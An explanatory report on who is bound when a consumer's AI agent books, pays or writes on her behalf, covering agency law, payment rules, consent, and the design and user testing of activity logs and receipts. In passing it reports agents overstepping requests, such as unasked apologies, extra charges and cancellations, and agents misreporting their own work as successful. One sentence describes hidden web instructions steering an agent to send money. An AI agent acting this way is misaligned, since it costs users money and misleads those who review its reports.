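The closest measured rate is the 37% from Yang and colleagues, which would give her seven or eight flawed reports a week. That figure covers programming and includes trivial errors. The invented 2% would be consistent with it if about one flawed report in 19 contained an error that mattered. If one in four did, she would get almost two such reports a week. No study appears to have measured how many flawed reports contain errors that matter, or the error rate for household errands. Errands may be easier to report accurately,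 since "email sent" is a simpler claim than "bug fixed", but the agent may also have fewer ways to test whether an errand worked.

At the 2% rate, she would have to check 50 reports on average to find one that was wrong. If each check took two minutes, that would be 100 minutes per error. Checking only the reports in which the agent claims success would probably save only a little time, because that will be most of them.

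## Whether a user has authorized what they never reviewed

A user who decides that checking every report takes too long may still owe money for something the reports left out. The law has rules for when a contract or payment counts as hers, and few depend on whether she reviewed it. Whether she consented in a moral sense is a separate question.

### Authority and ratification

Agency law covers people who act for others, such as an employee who orders stock for a shop. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006) is the usual statement of the US rules. It isn't a statute, but courts often follow it. English law has close equivalents to its main rules.

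An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to take the action. This authority also covers steps that are necessary or incidental to the principal's aim. A human assistant told to "sort out my move" could reasonably believe that this included booking a removal firm. But an assistant who knew that the user's tenancy ended on the 28th would have little reason to believe that she wanted her broadband to end on the 21st.

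An agent has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes the agent is authorized, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. For example, a user might tell a removal firm that her assistant is handling the booking, and privately tell the assistant not to spend more than £600. If the assistant accepts a quote of £640, he has no actual authority, but the contract still binds her because the firm couldn't have known about the limit.

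The Restatement, as quoted in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*, defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". Accepting the act afterward gives it the same effect as if the agent had been authorized from the start.

These rules don't apply directly to AI agents, because the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons. Its commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way the user didn't anticipate. This can leave the user worse off than if she had employed a human assistant. If the assistant ignored her instructions, he would be acting without actual authority, which would give her an argument against being bound by the contract. She doesn't have that argument if the software is only a tool, because a tool has no authority to exceed and its actions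 count as hers.

A court could still apply agency rules by analogy. It could also treat the company that provides the software as the agent, since a company is a legal person. Providers would probably resist this, because under the Restatement an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit and follow her lawful instructions.

### Silence after an unread log

Suppose the activity log shows that the agent accepted an extra £90 charge for stairs, but the user doesn't open the log for three weeks. If agency rules apply and the agent had no authority to accept the charge, her silence almost certainly doesn't ratify it, because having access to the log doesn't mean she knew what it contained. Under section 4.06 of the Restatement, a ratification doesn't bind someone who lacked knowledge of the material facts and was unaware of lacking it. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* (2025), a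 model instruction for juries in the western United States, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events.

Even explicit approval may not authorize what an agent has already done. If a user tells the agent on Friday that she is happy with whatever it did that week, she probably hasn't ratified any particular act, because her approval doesn't identify one. In California, a person can rescind a ratification made with imperfect knowledge of the material facts (*Ca. Civ. Code § 2314*).

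This protection has limits. *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services* (2018), the Ninth Circuit case behind the American Law Institute's summary, concerned companies whose marketing led to unlawful text messages from an outside firm. The court accepted that a principal can ratify an act without full knowledge of it if the principal knew enough that a reasonable person would have investigated, but it found no ratification on the facts. A notification reading "New removal total: £730" that the user swipes away comes much closer to meeting this standard than one line in a forty-line log.

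Once she knows about the booking, her conduct can also count as acceptance. Page, in *What Amounts To Ratification*, an older treatise on contracts, explains that a person who keeps the benefits of an unauthorized contract with full knowledge of the facts ratifies it. If she learns of the charge on Tuesday and lets the crew carry her furniture downstairs on the 28th, she will find it hard to disown the booking. She may also be liable if she knows the firm is relying on a mistaken booking and does nothing while it turns other customers away.

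All of this matters only if the contract didn't already bind her. The rules on electronic contracts often make it binding without ratification.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

The main US statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model text from 1999. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. Under section 14, two automated systems can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. A user therefore can't escape a contract merely by proving she never saw it.

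According to the Act's official commentary, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. For example, a business computer might order goods when stock information meets set parameters. Whoever sets those parameters decides in advance what the computer should buy. A user who types "sort out my move" has decided much less, and somebody else programmed the agent. The wording of section 14 still covers her, but the reasoning behind it is weaker in her case.

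Section 14 also leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law, so a court can still apply the law of mistake or refuse to enforce an unconscionable term.

Section 10 of the Act helps an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's automated system. If she personally orders 100 packing boxes instead of ten, on a website that gives her no chance to correct the order, she can undo it. She must promptly tell the seller, return the boxes or follow the seller's reasonable instructions, and not have benefited from the boxes. Section 10 does not cover mistakes made by her own agent, which are the kind she is most likely to face. For those, she has to rely on the contract or the general law of mistake.

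The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template for countries to enact. The Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method. A surprising outcome alone doesn't prevent this. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) adds that the person need not be aware of the system's individual operations.

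Under an optional article, the other party can't rely on an agent's action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that she didn't. Both conditions might hold if an agent booked six vans for a one-bedroom flat. The £90 charge for stairs would probably meet neither, since such charges are common and the firm has no reason to think she would object. The article doesn't protect a user who is surprised by an order that looks normal to the seller.

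In 2025 the European Law Institute, which drafts proposals for European law, published non-binding rules for "digital assistants" that make contracts for consumers. According to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), article 22 limits how far an assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer when those actions depart from reasonable expectations. At the webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang worried that this could be unfair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, warned that some of the rules might impose overly rigid obligations.

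Article 6 requires suppliers to let consumers confirm a contract or object to it, or to let them opt out entirely. If a consumer doesn't read notifications, a contract that needs her confirmation won't go ahead, but one that only gives her a chance to object will, just as if she had agreed. The institute and UNCITRAL are working on standard terms for such contracts in the project *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, which runs until March 2027.

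### Whose knowledge counts

Some contract rules depend on what a party knew. A seller who makes an obvious pricing mistake can sometimes escape the contract if the buyer knew about the mistake, but a buyer's software can complete the purchase before any person knows the price.

The Singapore Court of Appeal considered this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and a fault in its systems led B2C2's trading program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the traders on the other side were mistaken about the price. No one at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He hadn't expected anyone to trade at those prices by mistake, so the trades stood. Lord Mance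 dissented. He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew of the circumstances would have recognized an obvious error.

The majority's approach suits a program that always responds to the same inputs in the same way, as B2C2's did, but it is harder to apply to a consumer agent. Suppose the removal firm accidentally quotes £64 instead of £640, and the agent writes in its log that the price is probably a mistake before accepting it. The user didn't write the program, the developers have never heard of her move, and nobody has read the log. If only her own knowledge counts, the firm may have to honour the price. Under Lord Mance's approach, it has a good chance of getting out of the contract.

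UNCITRAL considered a rule on state of mind but left the matter to judges. One suggestion during drafting was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which it came into use. For consumer agents, that would mean considering both the user's instructions and the provider's design.

### Payments an agent makes

When an agent spends money, the user's quickest way to recover it is often through her bank, which must generally bear most of the loss from an "unauthorized" payment. In the US, Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic bank transfers. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit.

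If the consumer gives someone her card or login, however, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorized until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. Under the official commentary, she is fully liable even if the person exceeds the authority she gave. Disconnecting an agent in its own app may not end her liability for its later transfers, because the rule requires notice to the bank.

The exception refers to a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organization. A user could argue that the exception doesn't apply because she gave her card to a program, not a person. But then she may be unable to show that a person other than herself initiated the payment, which the definition also requires. If the company behind the agent counts as the person, the exception applies because she gave that company her card. She probably loses on either reading, though courts may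 see it differently. Lande (2026), writing for a law firm, warns in *New Reg E Liability* that AI agents could greatly increase banks' liability.

The question is harder when someone attacks the agent. A transfer is unauthorized if the person who initiated it obtained the consumer's card or login from her through fraud or robbery. Someone who hides instructions on a web page might get an agent to send money without obtaining either, and it is unclear whether the rule would cover that.

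The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from a US trade group for retail banks, treats these questions as unresolved. It notes that the bank must prove that a transfer was authorized. This may not help the user much, because under the exception the bank may only need to prove that she gave the agent access.

Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z, which treats a payment as authorized if the person making it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* suggests this standard arguably covers payments by an agent that exceeds its actual authority. However, a cardholder can dispute charges for goods or services that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, so she has a better chance of reversing an agent's purchase than she would with a debit card. The card networks also promise cardholders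 more protection than the law requires.

Under the EU's Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. A record that someone used her card or login doesn't necessarily prove that she consented. She must also take reasonable steps to keep her login details safe. If she hands them to an agent against the bank's terms, the bank may accuse her of gross negligence, which can make her liable for the whole loss. Online payments often require her to approve the amount and recipient with her bank. If she approves them without reading, she will struggle to argue that she didn't consent.

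| Payment | When it counts as authorized | User's share of an unauthorized payment |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card or bank transfer | Probably whenever she gave the agent access and hadn't told the bank to stop | Up to $50 or $500, or unlimited, depending on when she reports it |
| US credit card | The person paying had actual, implied or apparent authority | Up to $50 |
| EU payment | She consented in the form agreed with the bank | Usually up to €50, or all of it for fraud or gross negligence |
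| UK payment | She consented in the form agreed with the bank | Usually up to £35, or all of it for fraud or gross negligence |

The CFPB commentary describes three tiers of liability for US debit payments. The unlimited tier can apply if a consumer doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it. She can then be liable for later transfers that a prompt report would have prevented. This can happen even if she never read the statement, though an unread activity log probably can't ratify a contract.

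### How banks and regulators have responded

In autumn 2026, several large US banks moved to restrict agents. Citi doesn't allow third-party agents to log into customers' accounts or make transactions there, as Albu (2026) reported in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits until it establishes who is liable for the payments agents authorize. It also wants a human to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase also said it would block agents from client accounts.

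Banks have also been telling customers that the risk is theirs. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) describes warnings from major US banks. *AI Agent Liability*, a blog post by Inteligencia (2026), names Citi, PNC and Citizens, and *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a similar message from Wells Fargo.

Such terms can't override Regulation E. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a bank can't use an agreement to make a consumer bear more of an unauthorized transfer than the regulation allows. If the regulation already treats an agent's payment as authorized, the new terms mostly tell customers what the law would do anyway.

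PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. Signed payment mandates are one attempt to supply evidence of that authorization.

US regulators have so far offered little guidance. Chargeflow, a company that sells payment-dispute software, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. It also reports that on 25 September, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said this wasn't the time for new laws on agents and warned companies against using agents to shield themselves from blame. Courts may have to settle the matter. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers see conditions developing for litigation.

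### Does a general request amount to consent?

Courts have to decide who pays, and they can hold a user to a contract for reasons that have little to do with what she agreed to, such as protecting a seller who acted in good faith. Whether she consented depends instead on her and what she asked for.

On one view, a general request covers every means that a sensible person would foresee. Someone who asks a human assistant to arrange a move has agreed to a van, a deposit and many emails, and can't complain later that nobody asked her about the van. Her consent comes from the request, so it doesn't depend on whether she later reads the log. She also avoids having to think about the move, so it seems fair that she should accept some ordinary surprises.

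The opposing view is that consent doesn't cover actions the user couldn't have foreseen. An employer has a fair idea of what a human assistant will do, and the assistant will usually ask about anything odd because he could lose his job over it. Most users don't understand an agent that well, and its behavior may change after an update. A developer who has watched thousands of test runs might foresee an action that the person who typed the request could not.

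This second view needs a limit, or it would reward people for not looking. A user who could easily have learned what the agent does but chose not to is in a weaker position than one whom nobody told. The Restatement makes a similar distinction in a narrower setting. A principal can consent to otherwise disloyal conduct, such as an agent taking a commission from the other side, but only if the agent first discloses the material facts or the principal has made clear that she doesn't want to know them. Her consent must also concern a specific act, or a type of act she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship.

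An expected purchase is the easy case. If the user asked the agent to book a removal firm and the agent accepts a normal quote of £640, she has consented on either view, even if she never opens the confirmation. She has probably consented to the £90 charge for stairs too. She wouldn't have consented to a £6,000 bill, because agreeing to a type of purchase doesn't mean agreeing to pay whatever it costs.

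Suppose the agent also writes to her landlord about the final inspection and apologizes for a stain on the carpet, though nobody asked it to. The apology accepts blame and could cost her part of her deposit, which she had little reason to expect when she asked the agent to arrange a move. Defenders of general consent can point out that assistants apologize all the time, but a routine apology, such as "sorry for the short notice" to a removal firm, wouldn't put her deposit at risk.

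Unlike the purchase, the apology is also supposed to express the regret of the person who makes it, and she may feel none. If she feels sorry when she finds out, she can say so, but that would be a new apology. Agreeing to the agent's message afterwards can settle who is responsible for it, but doesn't make it sincere at the time it was sent. This is a reason to treat messages that express her feelings or admit fault as outside a general request, even when they are well written and little money is at stake.

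The hardest case is when the agent accepts arbitration terms. To complete the booking, it ticks a box agreeing to the removal firm's terms, which require disputes to go to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Accepting terms is a foreseeable part of booking a removal, and the user would probably have ticked the box herself without reading them. US courts generally enforce online terms if the website gave reasonably conspicuous notice and the customer clicked to agree, even if she didn't read them.

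Someone who thinks consent requires knowledge can reply that the user expected some terms but didn't know she was giving up her right to go to court. Most people who accept terms themselves don't know this either. If the agent's acceptance doesn't morally bind her for that reason, most online contracts don't morally bind the people who accept them. Some people would accept that conclusion, but it is an objection to standard terms in general rather than to agents.

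Unlike a person, an agent can process the whole document in seconds and mention the clause in its report. A user can understandably skip a document that would take her an hour to read, but it is less clear why she should go uninformed when her software has already processed the text.

The law can also avoid the question of consent by restricting the terms. In the UK, a statute treats an arbitration clause in a consumer contract as unfair for claims of £5,000 or less, so the user could take a dispute over a £730 removal to court even if the agent had accepted such a clause.

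Neither view alone works well for all three acts. General consent better explains why the user needn't review an ordinary booking. That consent should extend only to what someone in her position could expect from her request, including roughly how much it might cost her, and not to everything the developer could have predicted.

### Claims against the provider

The user may be bound by her contract with the removal firm and still have a good complaint against the company that made the agent. The European Law Institute separates the consumer's contract with the supplier of the digital assistant from her contract with the business the assistant deals with, and what is fair in one does not determine what is fair in the other.

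The removal firm received a normal acceptance and couldn't see the user's instructions. The user chose the agent and connected it to her accounts, so it is reasonable that she bears the loss rather than the firm. But the provider designed the agent, could test how it behaves, and could have made it ask about the extra charge. Providers are often better placed than users to prevent such mistakes.

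Agency law reaches a similar result with human assistants. An assistant who spends more than his employer allowed can bind the employer through apparent authority, but he also breaches his duty to stay within his actual authority. The employer pays the firm he dealt with and may recover the money from him. An AI agent has no money and owes no legal duties, so the user has to claim against the provider instead. UNCITRAL's model law does not affect any such claim.

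The claim could rest on the provider's contract, on negligence or product liability, or on a misleading description of what the agent does. Attendees at the symposium behind the Consumer Bankers Association's paper doubted that many people would succeed with small claims. Legal costs can exceed the loss, users have little power to negotiate terms, and most providers of online tools use arbitration clauses that prevent users from suing as a group. A user who objects to arbitration terms that her agent accepted may therefore have accepted arbitration terms herself when she signed up for the agent.

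If 10,000 users each lose £90 to the same fault, the total is £900,000, but a £90 claim may not be worth any one user's time. A provider could then have little financial reason to fix the fault unless a regulator acts or users can combine their claims.

US regulators could act against deceptive descriptions of AI agents. An FTC proposal would let companies reduce their liability through disclosures, but according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, a disclosure would have to be noticeable enough to change what consumers expect, and companies couldn't bury it in their terms of service. Under the proposal, a provider that advertises that its agent checks with the user before every purchase couldn't rely on a statement in its terms that the agent sometimes doesn't.

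### How much a reflexive click should count

The removal firm normally doesn't see whether the user approved a prompt, because the prompt appears in the agent's software and the firm receives only the booking. Her click therefore matters mostly in a dispute with the agent's provider, or with a bank that wants evidence of consent.

Providers such as Anthropic know from their own figures how readily people approve prompts, including dangerous ones, so they can't reasonably treat every click as proof that the user understood what she was approving. They will still want to treat the click as full consent, and their reasons are fair. The user had the chance to refuse, and if careless clicks counted for nothing, people would have no reason to be careful and providers could never rely on an answer.

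A reasonable compromise is to hold the user to what she could plainly read in the prompt. If it read "Confirm removal, £640", her click should count as agreement to pay £640, even if she wasn't paying attention. It shouldn't count as agreement to the other £90, or to arbitration terms behind a link. Between her and the provider, the provider should answer for what it left out, because it decided what to display. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues supports this, since people approved fewer harmful requests when the prompt included more of the relevant facts.

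The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act takes a similar view of fine print. In one of its examples, a buyer signs a standard form with a clause on page 3 agreeing to receive all notices electronically, though nothing else suggests that the buyer wants to deal that way. According to the example, this probably amounts to no more than the most formal kind of agreement.

"Always allow" deserves even less weight, because the user clicks it before the later requests exist. If she clicked it on a calendar invitation, that is good evidence that she approves of more calendar invitations, but poor evidence that she agreed to one that also sends her new address to 30 people, even if the software puts both in the same category.

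How quickly she approved each prompt could matter as well. A record of half-second approvals would help show that she read nothing, but in a dispute she would also be proving her own carelessness. The record would be more damaging to the provider if the provider also had it and kept sending her prompts in the same form.

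## Activity logs and action receipts

A user who disputes an agent's booking needs a record of what the agent did, what she had asked for and what the other company agreed to. She could also learn about the booking from this record before any dispute, if it contains the right facts and she reads it.

### Four records of one booking

If the agent accepts the removal firm's quote, that one act can leave four records. The raw log lists the agent's tool calls (its requests to use a tool such as a browser or an email account).

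| Record | Who writes it | What it can prove | Who can normally read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | The software the agent runs in | Which request the agent made and what came back | The provider, and the user if the product displays it |
| Agent summary | The agent | What the agent told the user | The user and the provider |
| Confirmation | The removal firm | That the firm accepted the booking, and on what terms | The user, the firm and any agent with access to her inbox |
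| Action receipt | The surrounding software, using the other records | As much as those records support | The user and anyone she shows it to |

The raw log is better evidence of an agent's actions than of their effects. *VeriCUA* (2026), which presents a system for checking agents' work on computers, describes two other checking methods that wrongly passed one task and wrongly failed another. In the first, the agent recorded three clips when the user had asked for one video, an error that showed up in the app's media store. In the second, the agent put a playback queue in the right order, but the methods failed the work because only the app's database showed that order.

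*Notarized Agents* (2026) argues that whoever writes a record should have been present at the event and be independent of the agent. The removal firm meets both conditions, but if the user disputes the £90 charge for stairs, the firm has a financial interest in what its confirmation shows. The firm also doesn't know what she asked her agent to do, so its confirmation can't show whether the booking went beyond her request.

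The agent's summary is weak evidence, but it may be the only record of why the agent chose this firm. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. These users doubted agent-written summaries and preferred records of observable actions. By that standard, the user would take the price of the removal from the firm's confirmation and treat the agent's reason for choosing the firm as a claim.

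### What a useful receipt contains

In the raw log, accepting the quote might look like this (the details here and in the receipt are invented):

```
2026-05-06T14:02:07  browser.click  element=412  text="Confirm"
page="booking/step-4"  status=200  duration_ms=812
```

The status code 200 means that the website answered the request normally. The entry doesn't include the firm, the price or the date of the move. A receipt for the same click could read:

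| What the user needs to know | Receipt | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Accepted a quote for a removal on 28 May | The log, matched with the firm's confirmation |
| Who it dealt with | Harlow Removals | The firm's confirmation |
| Which accounts it used | Your personal email and the card ending 4417 | The record of connected accounts |
| Which instruction it followed | "Sort out my move", 5 May. You did not approve this booking separately. | Your message and the approval record |
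| What you now owe | £730, including £90 for stairs. You have paid £100, and £630 is due on 28 May. | The confirmation and the firm's terms |
| Whether you can undo it | You can cancel until 20 May but will lose the £100. After that you owe the full £730. | The firm's terms |
| Proof from outside the agent | Confirmation HR-20417, received at 14:03 | A copy saved where the agent can't change it |

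Technical specifications tend to serve investigators better than users. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a security specification, requires a receipt to include the tool and its settings, the identities involved, the decision to allow or block the action, any approval, the outcome and a signature. An investigator could reconstruct a great deal from these fields, but no field is dedicated to what the user owes or how long she has to cancel.

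*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends showing users the consequential steps and the current state of the task, while letting developers open the full sequence and its errors. Forty log lines for the house move might then become three receipts, one each for the emails to the firms, the booking and the broadband cancellation.

The fields about money and cancellation are probably the hardest to fill automatically. The firm's terms might explain the deposit on one page and the deadline on another, and software would probably use a language model to find them. That model could misread the terms, so the receipt should link to the relevant clause and show which entries a model wrote. *When Agents Act Unwatched* similarly warns against using the label "verified" on its own. A record should instead show who or what did the checking, what evidence they used and how independent they were of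 the agent.

A receipt also shouldn't offer an undo button that reverses only part of an action. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes TaskVM, a control panel whose preview separates the effects it can reverse from those it can't. In the house move, software could delete the moving appointment from the user's calendar, but this wouldn't cancel the booking or recover the deposit.

### How software can make records trustworthy

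An agent acts by sending requests to the software around it, such as to click a button or send an email. That software can log each request as it carries it out, and should store the log where the agent has no permission to change it.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a separate component that must sign every request using the agent's credentials. The component records each request, including those it refuses. Actions such as editing a file on the user's own computer may need no credentials, so the component can't observe them directly. It labels the entries for these actions as reported by the software that runs the agent.

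Software can also tie the user's approval to one exact action. It does this with a hash function, which turns any data into a short string called a digest. The same data always gives the same digest, while even a small change gives a different one. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, sets out a procedure that would work as follows for the removal:

1. The agent prepares the booking without submitting it, including the firm, date, price and terms.
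2. The software computes a digest of the prepared booking and shows the user its details.
3. If she approves, the software stores her approval with the digest, her identity, an expiry time and a random number that it will accept only once. The approval in the slides lasts 15 minutes.
4. Just before submitting the booking, the software computes the digest again and checks that the facts she relied on, such as the price on the firm's website, haven't changed.
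5. If everything matches, it submits the booking and writes a receipt. Otherwise it stops and prepares a new request.

This procedure would catch a price that rose from £640 to £730 after she approved it, but not a £90 charge that was in the terms from the start, because the terms she failed to read would still match the digest. The software also has to build the approval prompt from the data it hashes. Otherwise the user could approve a harmless description while the digest covers something else.

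A log needs protection after the software has written it, because somebody might edit it to hide a mistake. One method is to include the previous entry's digest when computing each new one:

digest of entry *n* = hash(entry *n*, digest of entry *n* − 1)

In a hash-chained log with 40 entries, altering entry 12 changes its digest and those of the 28 entries after it. Anyone who kept a copy of the original last digest can recompute the chain and see that the new last digest doesn't match.

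However, a person who controls the log could edit entry 12 and recalculate the later digests. The change would be undetectable unless someone else had kept an old digest. *Agent Authenticator* therefore includes the latest digest with each signed request, so the services that receive requests hold copies. It also registers digests regularly with an outside service and sends a signed signal at intervals so that interruptions are visible. The paper calls this "tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof", because someone who controls the computer can still stop the recording but can't hide the gap.

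Even an unaltered chain can omit actions. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines a standard for records that nobody can later deny. For every action of certain chosen types, the log must establish which agent acted, the action's inputs and outputs, and its place in the sequence. If the chosen types include purchases and messages but not web forms, the log could meet this standard and still omit the broadband cancellation.

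*Notarized Agents* proposes that the receiving service sign the receipt. The service would sign with a secret key, so even someone with full control of the agent's software couldn't forge a receipt, and anyone with the matching public key could check the signature. The receipt is encrypted, and the agent's owner collects it from a shared log, checks the signature and decrypts it. But removal firms and broadband companies would have to adopt the system, and until they do, the user has to rely on their ordinary confirmation emails.

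### Signed mandates for payments

Payment protocols can use signatures to record what the user authorized. In the original version of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, this record is a signed digital statement called a mandate. The type of mandate depends on whether the user is present for the purchase.

If the user is present for a purchase, the seller signs the contents and price of the basket, and the user approves them with a signature from her own device, which creates a cart mandate. If she wants the agent to buy something later without her, she signs an intent mandate, which can set price limits, timing and other conditions. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

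Suppose she signs an intent mandate for a removal on 28 May costing no more than £700. If the agent accepts £730, the bank can see that the booking exceeded her limit. The software could also check the limit before paying and refuse the booking.

But an intent mandate for "whatever the move requires" would not settle most of the argument about scope. The signature proves someone used her key to sign certain terms, and she could sign a basket as carelessly as she taps "allow". A payment mandate also doesn't cover acts that involve no payment, such as cancelling her broadband or apologizing to her landlord.

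### Whether people find errors faster or more often

Users may not read a record even if it is true, complete and tamper-evident. A participant in *From Review to Reuse* who wrongly approved an agent's work compared it to a bank statement, where "you assume the summary is correct without checking each entry". Another participant didn't check the final spreadsheet because it was long.

Raw logs are usually much longer. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That is roughly 75,000 words of ordinary English, which would take five hours to read at 250 words a minute. Most of the record is irrelevant to any particular failure.

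Researchers have tried to make these records easier to use by grouping steps, drawing diagrams or taking the reader straight to the evidence. *HANSEL* (2026), for example, reopens the web pages an agent relied on, repeats its clicks and filters, and highlights the relevant text. The table compares six experiments on such displays, all published in 2026.

| Study | People | New display | Comparison | Correct, new against old | Average time, new against old |
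|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 20 | Diagram of the agent's steps | Terminal log | 95% against 76% | 44 s against 100 s |
| *AgentGUI* | 8 | Activity sorted by type | Ordinary dashboard | 93% against 80% | 90 s against 145 s |
| *From Review to Reuse* | 20 | Workflow diagram and chat | Chat alone | 65% against 30% | Not reported for the review |
| *HANSEL* | 14 | Reopened pages with highlights | Answer and source links | 82% against 75% | 130 s against 168 s, correct answers only |
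| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 | Requirements and assumptions linked to the record | Ordinary step-by-step record | 77% against 73% | 221 s against 233 s |
| *Task-State Governance* | 37 | Panel showing the current state | Chat and screen recording | 85% against 73% | Not reported for the questions |

The clearest improvement is in looking things up. Yan and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions about short stretches of a coding agent's work, and the diagram more than halved the time per question. *AgentGUI* found a smaller gain in speed, and its gain in accuracy was partly due to one low score with the old dashboard. In both experiments, the questions told people what to look for, whereas a user who doesn't suspect that her broadband is ending wouldn't know to look for that.

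A new display doesn't always improve comprehension much. *AgentStepper* (2026) tested a tool that lets developers inspect an agent's run step by step. People who used it had a median comprehension score of 67%, compared with 64% for the control group.

In *From Review to Reuse*, participants judged whether an agent had completed a task correctly, which is closer to what a user has to do. They used the workflow diagram in 23 sessions and chat alone in another 23. The diagram helped most when its structure revealed the error. In one task, the instructions had mixed up which articles should go to a team chat and which to a spreadsheet. Five of six people noticed the error with the diagram, and one of six without it. In another task, an agent read a list of old customer reviews but didn't use it to remove duplicates. Two of six people noticed with the diagram, and none of five without it.

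Every task in the comparison contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have got full marks. The diagram may therefore have helped partly by making people more suspicious. Still, among those who found the errors in the two tasks where the diagram showed them most clearly, 70% mentioned the diagram, which suggests it also provided useful evidence.

People reached the right verdict in 17 of the 23 sessions in which they compared sources, such as the instructions and the finished work, but in only one of the ten in which they looked at the output alone. More careful people may be more likely to compare sources, which could explain part of the difference. A receipt could make comparing easier by showing the original instruction beside the result.

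When researchers included correct work alongside errors, better displays saved people time but didn't clearly help them catch more errors. With *HANSEL*, people gave the right answer in 19 of 28 cases where the agent had been wrong, compared with 17 of 28 with ordinary links. Their confidence was also higher, at 6.05 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.82. Some people accepted an answer after seeing that the agent had taken the expected steps, without checking whether it had done them correctly.

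More worryingly, the published averages from the final experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues imply that people missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with the old display and 11 of 24 with the new one. The small gain in overall accuracy came from two correct answers that people rejected with the old display. People were also more confident when they missed an error with the new display (4.82 out of seven, compared with 3.64 with the old one). Its green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed, since they repeated the agent's mistaken claims about what it had completed.

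An earlier test in the same paper suggests that a flowchart of the process can be less useful than a list of requirements and assumptions. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with the list. They did different tasks with each format, which may explain some of the difference. People often accepted a wrong answer because the steps in the flowchart seemed reasonable. In the house move, the steps "compared quotes, chose a firm, booked" would seem reasonable no matter how much the firm charged for stairs.

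Participants particularly liked seeing the agent's assumptions, and some used them to find errors. This is a good reason to add a line such as "Assumed that you wanted the cheapest firm" to the removal receipt. The agent may be the only source for that line, so the receipt should mark it as the agent's account.

It is unclear how much screenshots help by themselves, because both displays in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final experiment included them. *HANSEL* shows that replaying steps can save time when an agent has looked something up. Replaying a purchase is riskier, since pressing "Confirm" again might book a second van.

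The *Task-State Governance* panel may have made people less overconfident. Participants were about 70% confident whether they used the panel or chat with a screen recording, but they got every part of a question set right 57% of the time with the panel and 45% without it. This evidence is weak because only eight people provided matched results for question accuracy. Participants also trusted the panel more, but they corrected the agent's work successfully just as often without it, so better records may increase trust more than control.

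All these experiments required people to review the work. In everyday use, reviewing 20 tasks a week at 221 seconds each would take about 74 minutes, and many users won't spend that long. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who mostly relied on spot checks and rules of thumb. Developers who helped design *InconLens* (2026), a tool for comparing agents' runs, wanted summaries they could expand to see the original logs. Receipts could work the same way, showing the price and deadline first and letting users open the forty log lines if something looks wrong.

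### What current products show

Consumer products offer several kinds of history but no single record of everything done in a user's name. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises an audit trail but doesn't specify how long it is kept or whether Muse or Sentinel writes it. A trail written by Sentinel would be better evidence because Sentinel runs separately from the agent whose actions it records.

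OpenAI separates its histories by product and by where the work runs. According to its release notes for business users, cloud conversations in ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks, appear on all the user's devices. Local conversations stay on one computer, and Codex has a separate history. Someone who uses all three may have to look in three places to find which agent changed a file.

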